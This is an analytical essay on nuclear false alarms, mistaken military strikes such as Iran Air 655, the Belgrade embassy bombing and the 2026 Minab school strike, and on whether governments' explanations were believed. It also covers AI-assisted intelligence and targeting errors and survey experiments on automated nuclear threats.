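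Historians disagree about how near war was. Those who accept the board's view cite the air units' alert and Gordievsky's reports of alarm in Moscow. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. More recently, the historian Simon Miles has argued that the scare is largely a myth and that RYAN was not yet working properly in 1983. The dispute is mostly about what a few Soviet leaders believed, and many of the Soviet records that might settle it are still closed. The alert is better documented than the fear said to have caused it, and some precautions during a rival's nuclear exercise would be normal.

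The two governments did not discuss the alert at the time. American officials learned only afterwards how the exercise might have looked to the Soviets, partly from Gordievsky's reports to the British.

### The Norwegian rocket

On January 25, 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rise off the coast of Norway. It looked to them like a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to blind Russian radars before a larger attack. According to IPS, President Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear command system switched on. The rocket carried instruments to study the northern lights. It flew away from Russia and came down in the sea after about 24 minutes.

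Norway had truthfully explained the launch to Russia weeks earlier, but the Russian bureaucracy lost the notice before it reached the radar operators. The cause of the false alarm was easy to find because the rocket was real and had an owner, a purpose and a schedule.

As the minutes passed, Russian officers could follow the rocket's path, and the satellites Russia still had watching the American missile fields showed no launches. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Some specialists doubt that he ever came close to a decision, and relations with Washington were good enough that a surprise attack would have made little sense. What he was told during those minutes, and by whom, is still uncertain.

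### A report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the incident for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four anonymous sources. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and the other two said that military aircraft were already in the air.

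The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command who had put intelligence about the ship's manifest into a chatbot. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent it out.

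Officials called off the operation after looking more closely at the underlying intelligence. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), they did so shortly before it was due to begin, and had not known until then that AI had helped prepare the report. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

CNN could not learn what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that its destination is also unknown. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The Pentagon did not comment. There is no public sign that Beijing noticed the aircraft or that Washington told Beijing anything. The most important gap is that nobody has publicly explained why the chatbot got the cargo wrong. Saying that the chatbot misidentified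 it does not explain the error, just as saying that the warning computer showed missiles that were not there would not have explained the 1979 alarm.

If the boarding had gone ahead, China would have been right to treat it as deliberate, because officers would have ordered it, even if they did so based on a false report. American officials might then have struggled to say whether the same software had shaped other reports about Chinese ships.

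### What an opaque system would take away

The table compares the five alarms that officials rejected at the time. It leaves out the 1983 war scare, which had no single moment when officials rejected an alarm.

| Alarm | Why officials rejected it | What investigators learned about the cause | What the rival heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Satellites and radars saw no missiles | Test data had reached live screens, but nobody could reproduce how | A sharp reply after 25 days |
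| June 1980 | Sensors saw nothing, and the displays disagreed | Probably a faulty chip | That human judgment would prevent a war |
| September 1983 | Only five missiles, from a system Petrov distrusted | Sunlight on high clouds | Nothing until the 1990s |
| January 1995 | The rocket flew away from Russia | A research rocket and a lost notice | Yeltsin's public remark the next day |
| Spring 2026 | A closer look at the underlying intelligence | A chatbot misidentified the cargo, for unknown reasons | Nothing, as far as is public |

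Finding the cause of the old alarms mattered for repairs but had little to do with stopping them, though people sometimes say the alarms were safer because engineers could find the cause. In 1979, officers rejected the warning within minutes, while investigators failed to reproduce the fault in four months. In 1980, SAC shut down its engines long before anyone suspected the chip. NORAD's computers were also not easy to understand. GAO counted 84 of them, running more than 10 million software instructions.

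The officers could do without an explanation because they had other evidence, and such evidence can still be available when a system is opaque. If a trained model raised an alarm for reasons nobody understood, an officer with a separate line to the radars could still see that they showed nothing.

The danger arises when one model reads all the sensors and the officer sees only its conclusion. If satellites and radars each give a false report on one night in 100, independently, both will do so on the same night about once in 10,000 nights, or every 27 years. If a single model reads both and itself falsely reports an attack on one night in 100, an officer who sees only its conclusion will get a false alarm three or four times a year.

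Combining the evidence also removes the less obvious clues that an alarm is false. In June 1980, the numbers looked random and differed from one command post to another. A chatbot usually produces a fluent, consistent account whether or not it is true, and everyone who receives the report reads the same account. In the Chinese ship case, software combined separate public information and signals intelligence into one finding, and the standard format hid that software had done this. NORAD had made a similar mistake when it used the format of a real warning for its test message.

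After June 1980, SAC told its duty officers that under most conditions they should compare the sensors' own data with NORAD's before alerting the bombers. The same rule would suit an opaque model. In the 2026 case, someone would have had to read the manifest before the aircraft took off, which takes little effort and does not require understanding the chatbot.

Time is harder to protect, because a missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive within minutes. On October 3, 1979, a radar mistook a piece of an old rocket falling from orbit for a missile launched off Oregon. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom recalls wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". Opacity does not shorten a missile's flight. But armed forces often adopt automation in order to act faster, and they may use up the time in which someone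 would have checked. (The designers of Perimeter wanted the opposite, a system that would let a leader wait out a doubtful warning.)

More time helps only if someone has a reason to use it. Because ships are slow, the Americans could presumably have spent hours on the manifest, but the report seemed so ordinary that they nearly did not look. Automation bias may be part of the reason, though an official who does not know that software wrote a standard report is trusting the format and the analyst more than the machine.

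An opaque weapon would also take away the assurance that Muskie gave the Soviet ambassador. He could say that a false signal would not lead to an attack without a person's approval, and this was true whatever had gone wrong with the computer. A government whose vessel fires without human approval cannot say this. If a person approves each attack but relies on a machine for the facts, the government can still say it, but the other side has less reason to be reassured.

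### Robustness or luck

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war in June 1980. People had caught the electronic failure. Brown drew the same lesson from the 1979 false alarm, writing to Carter that the system corrected its errors before they could cascade.

Their figures give this view some support. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, American officers held 147 conferences to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. Only four events led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officers, and none led to a missile attack conference, the last step, which brings in the president. Because the system filters out nearly everything at the first two stages, it has a good deal of room for error.

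The political scientist Scott Sagan reads the same events differently. He sees false alarms as a normal product of a complicated system, and argues that officials who blamed a chip or a misplaced tape were avoiding the question of how they had designed it. He also argues that if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis, officers might have been jumpier and launched the bombers.

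The coincidence he describes was plausible. On March 15, 1980, Soviet submarines fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands during troop training, and one looked from its early path as if it might land in the United States. If the chip had failed that night instead of 11 weeks later, the satellites would have been detecting real launches while the displays showed an attack. The officers' best reason for rejecting the June alarm would have been gone, or at least much weaker. But they would still have had the erratic numbers, and the radars would soon have shown where the missiles were going.

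The repairs support both views, since the measures taken after 1979 probably prevented another alarm of that kind but could not prevent one caused by a faulty chip. In March 1980, Hartinger wrote that stringent safeguards would prevent a repetition, and less than three months later bomber crews started their engines again. In 1985, GAO told Congress that NORAD had dealt with the known problems but that "the false events have not stopped". Brown had told Carter in 1980 to be ready for another, unrelated malfunction.

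A system can get better at rejecting false alarms partly by getting worse at recognizing real ones. Hart and Goldwater noticed an "air of confusion" after officers had found the June data false, and asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. No real attack has tested whether officers would recognize one.

Counting the wars that did not happen does little to show whether robustness or luck prevented them. If each of the 147 possible threats had carried the same independent risk of war, the absence of a war would rule out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 2% per threat. At the rate these threats occurred, a 2% risk would have made war about 86% likely within a year, so the count does not exclude even risks that nobody takes seriously. If only the four most serious events are counted, the absence of a war rules out only risks above 53%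 per event.

Survivorship may also bias the sample. In 1,000 hypothetical histories with six serious alarms each, and a 20% chance that any one alarm leads to a nuclear war, about 262 would have no war. People in those histories would look back on six alarms that officers had caught in time. If the risk were 1%, about 941 histories would look the same. Someone who initially thought the two risks equally likely could therefore take the peaceful record as evidence for the lower one, at odds of about 3.6 to 1. But some philosophers object that people who could not have observed the other outcome should not count their own survival as evidence, which would leave the odds even. The objection does not fully apply, because a nuclear war would probably leave some historians alive, but it is a reason not to take much comfort from the total.

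How officers caught each alarm is better evidence. In 1979 and 1980 they relied mainly on a check that engineers had designed for the purpose, which several people in different places applied. That looks robust, at least when tensions are low. In September 1983, much may have depended on how one officer felt about a new machine, and in November on Perroots's instinct. In 2026 someone looked again shortly before an armed boarding, and Schuler's account gives no sign that a procedure required it. CNN reported that the US military and intelligence agencies had no single standard for verifying information produced by AI.

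Secrecy further reduces the number of known cases. NORAD kept no count of its equipment errors before June 1980, although its spokesmen thought there might be two or three a year. Petrov's alarm stayed secret for years, and the incident with the Chinese ship is known only because four people spoke to CNN. If an analyst's chatbot had been wrong about a ship, but the navy had boarded it and found something else suspicious, the error might never have come to light.

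## Attacks made in error and whether the explanations were believed

In all of those false alarms, officials stopped before anyone used force. A government whose forces have killed foreigners or crossed a border by mistake has a harder task, because it must persuade the injured state that it did not intend the act. Six cases since 1962 leave enough evidence to compare what governments said, what they could prove, and how the other side responded. People made the fatal decisions in most of these cases, so the governments were usually better able to explain themselves than a state with an opaque automated weapon would be.

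### A shot that Moscow had not ordered

On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet missile battery in eastern Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without orders from Moscow, killing the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Soviet officers on the island expected an American attack at any hour, and Cuban gunners had started firing at low-flying American planes that morning. When the U-2 appeared, two Soviet generals could not reach their commander, General Issa Pliyev, so they gave the order themselves.

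President Kennedy's advisers assumed that Soviet leaders had ordered the shootdown. A conciliatory letter from Khrushchev had arrived the evening before and a much tougher one that morning, so the shot looked like part of a turn toward confrontation. Kennedy called it an escalation, and Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, said he did not know how to interpret it. Days earlier, the group had agreed to attack any missile site that brought down a U-2, but Kennedy decided to wait.

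Khrushchev did not explain the shootdown to Washington before the crisis ended. On October 28 he wrote to Fidel Castro that "you" had shot down the plane, apparently believing that Cubans had fired. His defense minister knew that Soviet forces had done it and told their commanders in Cuba that they had been too hasty. If Khrushchev had sent Kennedy an honest explanation that night, he might have wrongly blamed the Cubans.

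The two leaders settled the crisis without any explanation of the shootdown. On the evening of October 27, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would shoot back if it lost another plane, and privately offered to remove American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev agreed the next morning to withdraw his missiles from Cuba. Many historians think the shootdown hurried both leaders by showing them how little they controlled. Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" should work in roughly this way, though neither leader had made such a threat on purpose.

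Another American U-2 strayed over the Soviet Far East that same day, and in this case there was an explanation. Khrushchev complained that his forces could easily have taken it for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy replied that the plane had been sampling the air for traces of Soviet nuclear tests, and that the pilot had made a serious navigational error and called for help on open radio. The Soviets may have been able to check the radio call through their listening posts. But Khrushchev had already agreed to withdraw his missiles, so the exchange is weak evidence of how he would have received the explanation a day earlier.

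### Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

Within hours, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the plane had been outside the commercial air corridor and descending toward the ship. He was repeating what the crew had reported. But a Navy inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty found from the tapes of the ship's Aegis combat system that the airliner had been inside the corridor, climbing, and transmitting a civilian code. Fogarty's team suggested that the crew, under great stress, had expected an attack and unconsciously distorted the data to match that expectation.

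Later analysts proposed that a change in track numbers contributed to the error. The combat system had given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone on the Vincennes who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the American aircraft instead of the airliner.

The United States published much of the inquiry that August, although it contradicted both the crew and the Pentagon's first account. The findings should have been fairly persuasive because they embarrassed the side that published them, but Iran still maintained that the attack was deliberate, arguing that such an advanced ship could not have confused an airliner with a much smaller fighter. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that later investigations, including one by Newsweek, blamed errors by overwhelmed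 personnel. But Newsweek also reported in 1992 that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters when it fired, which the Pentagon's public account had concealed, so Iranians could reasonably have wondered whether other facts were missing.

The Navy disciplined nobody, and the captain later received a medal for his time in command. President Reagan offered compensation within about a week, but Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, and the United States did not agree to pay until 1996. It then paid $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

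Fifteen days after the shooting, Iran accepted a UN ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Some historians think Iranian leaders saw the attack as a sign that the United States was about to join the war on Iraq's side. If they are right, Iran's disbelief in the American explanation helped end the war. Iran also had other strong reasons to stop, since it was losing on the ground and short of money.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

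On the night of May 7, 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Three Chinese citizens died. President Clinton apologized in public within days, and his defense secretary blamed an outdated map.

In June, Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering took a much fuller account to Beijing. The CIA had proposed the target, the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency a few hundred meters from the embassy. An officer had estimated its position by comparing its street number with numbers on parallel streets, a technique suited to navigating on foot. The databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. One intelligence officer had doubted the location, but his doubts did not stop the strike. George Tenet, the CIA director, told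 Congress that the upkeep of databases had "suffered in recent years as our workforce has been spread thin", a remark TRT World quoted again in 2026.

Pickering's account identified the step that went wrong, the checks that failed and why they failed. Few governments have given a rival such a full explanation of a lethal mistake. China's government called the account "anything but convincing" and refused to accept that the bombing was an accident. Chinese officials did not believe that American intelligence could fail to locate an embassy that American diplomats had visited. The target also looked suspicious because it was the only one the CIA had nominated in the whole campaign. That October, two European newspapers reported that the United States had bombed the embassy deliberately because it was relaying Yugoslav military communications. American and British officials denied this, and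 nobody has produced documents proving it.

Crowds in Beijing stoned the American embassy in May 1999, and China suspended military contacts and talks on human rights. Relations recovered, although the two governments still disagreed about intent. The United States agreed to pay $4.5 million to the families of the dead and the injured and $28 million for the Chinese embassy building, while China paid $2.87 million for damage to American missions. In November, the two governments reached a deal on China's entry to the World Trade Organization. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others the following April, but China said this did not settle the matter.

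### A missile in Pakistan and drones over Poland

On March 9, 2022, an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew about 124 kilometers into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's military announced the intrusion the next day, before India had said anything. On March 11, India said a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance had caused an accidental launch, called the incident deeply regrettable, and ordered an inquiry.

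India offered Pakistan almost no evidence. Pakistan asked why India had not used the military hotline, how it kept such missiles from firing accidentally, and whether its armed forces had really been in control of this one. It also asked for a joint investigation, which India refused. In August, India changed its explanation from a malfunction to human error and dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures. Pakistan rejected the Indian inquiry as inadequate and again asked for a joint one. According to papers from a later court case, the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors attached.

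Pakistan did not retaliate. Bloomberg reported that Pakistani forces had prepared to fire a similar missile but held back because something about the launch seemed wrong. Pakistani radar had followed a single missile that changed course and came down in farmland, and no second missile followed. A deliberate attack would normally have involved a warhead and a target, so these observations probably mattered more to Pakistan than India's statement, which came two days later.

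The Polish case is less clear. On the night of September 9–10, 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace during a large attack on Ukraine, and NATO jets shot down a few of them. Most seem to have been cheap decoys without explosives. Russia's defense ministry said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland and offered to consult. Belarus said jamming had sent the drones off course and that it had warned Poland about them.

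Jamming was a plausible explanation, since Ukraine routinely interferes with satellite navigation to send drones off course, and stray drones had crossed into NATO countries before. But there had never been so many in one night, they kept coming for hours, and several came through Belarus. Polish leaders concluded that Russia had sent them on purpose, perhaps to test how NATO would react. President Trump said it could have been a mistake, and Prime Minister Donald Tusk publicly contradicted him. The drones' lack of explosives did little to settle the argument, because a state probing air defenses would also have sent cheap decoys.

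Russia may not have known where all the drones had gone. A jammed drone on a programmed route may send back no data, so its operators might learn of the border crossing from the news. A government in that position can truthfully deny intent but has little evidence to offer. It may also have been careless about flying so near the border, in which case the crossing was neither ordered nor purely accidental. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called the flights reckless whether or not Russia had intended them.

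Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, and the alliance sent more aircraft and air defenses to its eastern flank. This response made sense under any of the three explanations, so the allies did not need to agree on one. Polish officials first blamed a drone for wrecking a house in the village of Wyryki that night, but a missile from a Polish fighter had probably done it.

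### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. AP (2026) reports that the research group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media report 168 deaths. In a July letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), American senators wrote that the reported toll would make the strike the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

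An explanation could have shown whether American forces were trying to spare civilians, which matters to anyone deciding whether to believe an American promise of restraint. It could not have prevented war, because the United States was already bombing Iran.

Most of the mistake can now be explained. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of it. According to Air Force Times, satellite images studied by Amnesty International show that a wall was built between them sometime from 2013 to 2016. In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the tool was not connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry,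 and its replacement is years late. So the people preparing targets in 2026 still had the building listed as military.

Several checks could have caught the error. Intelligence officers are supposed to verify old target data against newer imagery, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report. Three sources told CNN that officials bypassed repeated warnings to do so, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An optional vetting step also tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but nobody has said publicly whether Central Command, which ran the war, used it. AP reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth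 had shrunk the office that was updating the list of sites to avoid. A former official from that office said people in the Pentagon knew the list was out of date.

A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. It ruled out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door. This fits the stale-data explanation, because a planner who believed the building was military would also have aimed at it. The strike's precision therefore doesn't show whether anyone knew it was a school.

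### What Maven contributed

The role of the Maven Smart System, which helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets that day, remains in dispute. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said that fixed sites like the Minab base normally come from lists analysts have built over decades, and that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. An internet search would have turned up the school. On this account, software might even have prevented the strike if someone had used it to compare old and new satellite images.

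By the autumn, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review were giving Bloomberg a less flattering account, which EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes. They said that military records still listed the school as a Guard facility, and that Maven included it among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day. The software had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site.

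The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because Albergotti's sources were mostly describing how targeting usually works, while Bloomberg's were describing this strike. Both trace the error to an old record that people had failed to correct, but they differ over whether Maven made it less likely that someone would notice the error. To settle this, investigators would need to know what the same officers would have done with more time and a list produced more slowly, which logs don't record.

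Reports also conflict about what the language model inside Maven did. The New York Times says that Anthropic's Claude does not directly create targets, while Air Force Times says that Claude ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications. If a model did rank this site, the reason for its rank may be the only opaque part of the affair. Investigators can trace the label "military" to a database entry and a note from 2019.

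*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, has responded with changes meant to make the system review the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target. The company could do this without settling who was to blame. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", whoever or whatever made the decision.

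### Nine months without an official account

President Trump first said that Iran had hit the school. Hegseth declined to support this claim, and three current and former defense officials disputed it, The Intercept (2026) reported. When a reporter asked why he was the only official blaming Iran, Trump answered, "Because I just don't know enough about it", and said he would accept the inquiry's findings, according to Samaa TV. In late June he said he had not read the Pentagon's report and added, "I don't think it was us".

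Stewart and Zengerle (2026) report that an early internal inquiry by his own military contradicted him, finding that American forces were probably responsible. The nearest thing to a public admission came on May 19, when Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, answered questions in Congress about 39 strikes on Iranian schools and health facilities. He said that only the one in Minab "correlated with a U.S. strike", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site*. He called the school's location an active Revolutionary Guard base. When Representative Adam Smith pressed him to accept responsibility, Cooper said that the investigation was complex and unfinished. Smith replied, "I do not trust that answer," according to Common Dreams.

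Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that the UN investigators wrote to Washington three times without getting a reply, and that the White House and State Department dismissed their findings. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold back their own report until after the midterm elections. The elections took place on November 3, and O'Connor found the report still unpublished on November 26. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon admitted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

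Iran has taken full advantage of the silence. Its negotiators called themselves "Minab 168", and its soccer players wore "#168" pins when they arrived at the World Cup. Iranian state media reported that by November an Iranian court was holding a trial over the strike (Press TV, *Iran vows to 'neither forgive nor forget' as trial probes US massacre*, 2026) and that Iran had sent evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries (Press TV, *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack*, 2026). Iran's ambassador to the UN has treated the use of AI in the war as a further offense. He told the Security Council in November that such technology increases the risk of miscalculation and civilian deaths, and condemned its use for aggression. He probably would not have accepted an American statement blaming the software as an excuse.

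Much of the true explanation is therefore public, but it comes from anonymous officials. A leak can inform historians, but it does little to reassure an adversary because no government has staked its reputation on it or made any promises based on it.

### Why good explanations failed to persuade

The table sets out what each government offered besides its denial of intent.

| Case | Explanation | How the other side took it | What else the responsible government did |
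|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 over Cuba, 1962 | None before the settlement | Americans assumed an order from Moscow | Rebuked its officers and withdrew the missiles |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Detailed, and contrary to the first account | Iran called the attack deliberate | Paid after eight years and punished nobody |
| Belgrade embassy, 1999 | Very detailed, delivered in person | China rejected it | Apologized, paid and dismissed one officer |
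| BrahMos missile, 2022 | Brief, and later revised | Pakistan asked for a joint inquiry | Dismissed three officers |
| Drones over Poland, 2025 | A denial, with jamming suggested by Belarus | Poland rejected it and allies disagreed | Offered consultations |
| Minab school, 2026 | No published findings | Iran calls it a massacre | Has not accepted responsibility |

Belgrade is the strongest evidence that a good reconstruction may not settle a dispute. The American account was detailed, unflattering and probably true, but China publicly rejected it. The BrahMos case suggests that a full explanation is not always necessary either, because India explained very little and Pakistan still did not retaliate. The U-2 shootdown, the most dangerous of the six incidents, ended well with no explanation.

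A reputation for competence made the excuses harder to believe. Iran thought that an Aegis cruiser could not mistake an Airbus for a fighter, and China thought that the CIA could not get an embassy's location wrong. As the earlier arithmetic suggested, people are less likely to accept that an attack was an accident if they believe the force seldom has accidents. Armed forces advertise their precision to deter enemies, but this also makes it harder to convince others that a strike was a mistake.

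First accounts also tended to be wrong. Crowe said the airliner was descending, India blamed a malfunction, Washington at first blamed an old map for the embassy strike, and Trump blamed Iran for the Minab strike. Most of these officials probably believed what their subordinates had told them. But when an explanation changes, observers have trouble telling whether a government is correcting an honest mistake or revising a cover story. Yet a government that waits for certainty looks evasive, as the Pentagon does over Minab, and Pakistan thought even India's two-day delay was too long. A government might do better to say at once what it knows about its own orders, and to say nothing about causes until it has checked them.

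However, public rejection is poor evidence of private disbelief. China's leaders faced furious crowds in the streets and had a claim for compensation to pursue, and accepting the American account would have weakened their position on both. Pakistan's demand for a joint inquiry embarrassed India without harming Pakistan. Either government may have privately reached a more charitable conclusion.

On June 8, 1967, Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship off the Sinai coast, and killed 34 of its crew. Israel apologized, said its forces had mistaken the ship for an Egyptian one, and later paid compensation. The US government officially accepted this explanation, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk wrote afterwards that he had never been satisfied with it. A government may accept a friendly state's account despite its own officials' doubts, and reject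 a hostile state's account that some of its officials may believe. In both cases, the relationship between the states seems to have mattered more than the evidence. Trump and Tusk's argument over the drones suggests something similar, since both had access to much the same facts.

### Payment, punishment and restraint

Iran and China each accepted compensation, but it does not seem to have changed their views about whether the United States had meant to strike. The theory of costly signals roughly predicts this, because a rich state that had meant to strike could pay just as easily. The $32.5 million that the United States paid over Belgrade was less than 2% of the cost of one B-2. Payment was still useful because it let both governments close a claim and get on with other business while disagreeing about the facts.

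Punishing officers is slightly better evidence that an attack was an error, since dismissed officers might reveal a secret order, but neither Pakistan nor China said that the dismissals had satisfied it. Failing to punish probably hurts a state's credibility more than punishing helps it. The United States gave the captain of the Vincennes a medal, which gave Iranians an argument that radar tapes could not rebut, although the citation covered his whole period in command.

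Restraint after the attacks seems to have mattered most. The Soviet batteries shot down no more planes, and no second missile followed the BrahMos. NATO went on bombing Yugoslavia but did not hit another Chinese building. The injured states could see this for themselves, and each day without another attack made a deliberate campaign against them less likely. They also held back, which allowed time for more evidence to arrive. Kennedy did not attack the missile site, Pakistan did not fire back, and Poland chose consultations.

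These incidents support only limited conclusions. Governments that showed restraint often wanted to avoid war anyway. China could not easily have retaliated against the United States in 1999, and it had a trade deal to finish. None of the six incidents started a war, so they cannot show what would have turned one into a war. If a clear explanation stopped a retaliation at the last minute, it might also leave little public record, which would make explanations look less useful than they are.

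Explanations had uses besides persuading the injured state. Pickering's account showed which databases the CIA had to repair, and the Aegis tapes corrected a false story the US military had told the American public. Because India knew which procedure its officers had broken, it could promise that a launch like the one in 2022 would not happen again, even if Pakistan doubted the rest of its explanation.

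## Survey experiments on automated threats and accidents

No two of these incidents differed only in whether a machine was involved, so they cannot show how much the machine matters. Researchers can test this with a survey experiment, in which they give randomly chosen groups the same story with one detail changed. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, that detail caused the difference. The drawback is that respondents usually decide alone, in a few minutes, and face no consequences.

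### Retaliation for a machine's accident

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence: Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, ran two experiments on American national security experts. In one, a rival's weapon accidentally killed American troops, and the experts thought the accident more deserving of retaliation when the weapon was AI-enabled than when only human operators were involved. In the other, the experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analyzed the intelligence than when people had.

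The first result suggests that saying "the machine malfunctioned" may not calm the other side. By the earlier calculation, a victim should be less suspicious when the weapon might misfire, because an accident is easier to believe. But the experts were judging an accident, and if they accepted that it was one, they had little suspicion to lose, so something else must have made them readier to retaliate. They may have blamed the rival for fielding such a weapon, or expected the software to repeat its mistake unless someone forced the rival to withdraw it. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a study of American attitudes to autonomous weapons, cites psychological research suggesting that people tolerate human errors much more readily than machine errors.

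A wish to punish carelessness would lower the threshold for retaliation. In the earlier example with a 75% threshold, the victim gained 1 by retaliating if the attack was deliberate and lost 3 if it was not. If punishing a careless government is worth 2 to the victim, it loses only 1 by retaliating for an accident, and the threshold falls to 50%. The technical record that lowered suspicion to 55% would then no longer prevent retaliation. If punishing carelessness is worth more than 3, the victim would retaliate even with conclusive proof of an accident.

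The second result seems more reassuring in one respect, because caution about AI analysis could stop a government from acting on a false report. The same caution would also make officials slower to act on a true report, and it depends on their knowing that AI did the analysis. The officials who nearly ordered the boarding of a Chinese ship in 2026 did not learn that until late.

The two reactions could also conflict. If an AI system reported that a rival's autonomous vessel had killed American sailors, the source of the report would encourage restraint, while the vessel's autonomy would encourage retaliation. The Cato Institute's *Perceptions of AI and Crisis Decision Making*, a summary of the same research, notes that theories of how states behave often rest on how leaders perceive a rival. A theory that treats all accidental killings alike would not account for either reaction.

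Real accidents are harder to sort into human and machine errors. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe how Patriot air-defense missiles killed three people in two accidents in 2003. The automated system misidentified aircraft, but organizational practice also favored leaving it on its automatic settings. A government could truthfully blame either the machine or its crews. If the experts' answers are a guide, it would do better to stress the crews' role, while its rival would have reason to stress the machine's.

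### A Russian threat over Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more effective. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon against targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO attacks the invading forces with missiles or strike aircraft. One group read that Putin himself would make the final decision. The other read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, and that a computer would make the final decision.

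Both groups also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and the second group read that the automated system was switched on. This removed the doubts a real target would have about whether the system existed and was running. The results therefore give only weak support to the idea that a claim of automation would work if the target doubted it.

The first study surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023, and the second surveyed about 1,060 in February 2024. The second left out the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a person might be able to override a real system. In October 2024, a third study used the milder wording with 117 members of Parliament (MPs), who each read both versions in random order. The table includes the MPs' average estimates from *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the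 paper.

| Respondents | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Perceived chance of mistaken use if it does not | Willingness to cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | 12.3 points higher with automation | Over 13 points higher | Lower, with 20% strongly opposed instead of 10.9% |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | Higher | Lower, but possibly by chance |
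| 117 MPs | 39.1% instead of 38.5%, no clear difference | 28.2% instead of 26.3%, no clear difference | About 9 points lower |

No effect was clear in all three studies. Automation made the public think nuclear use was more likely, but it did not clearly change the MPs' estimates. It made the MPs less willing to cross the line, but this effect was clear among the public only with the stronger wording.

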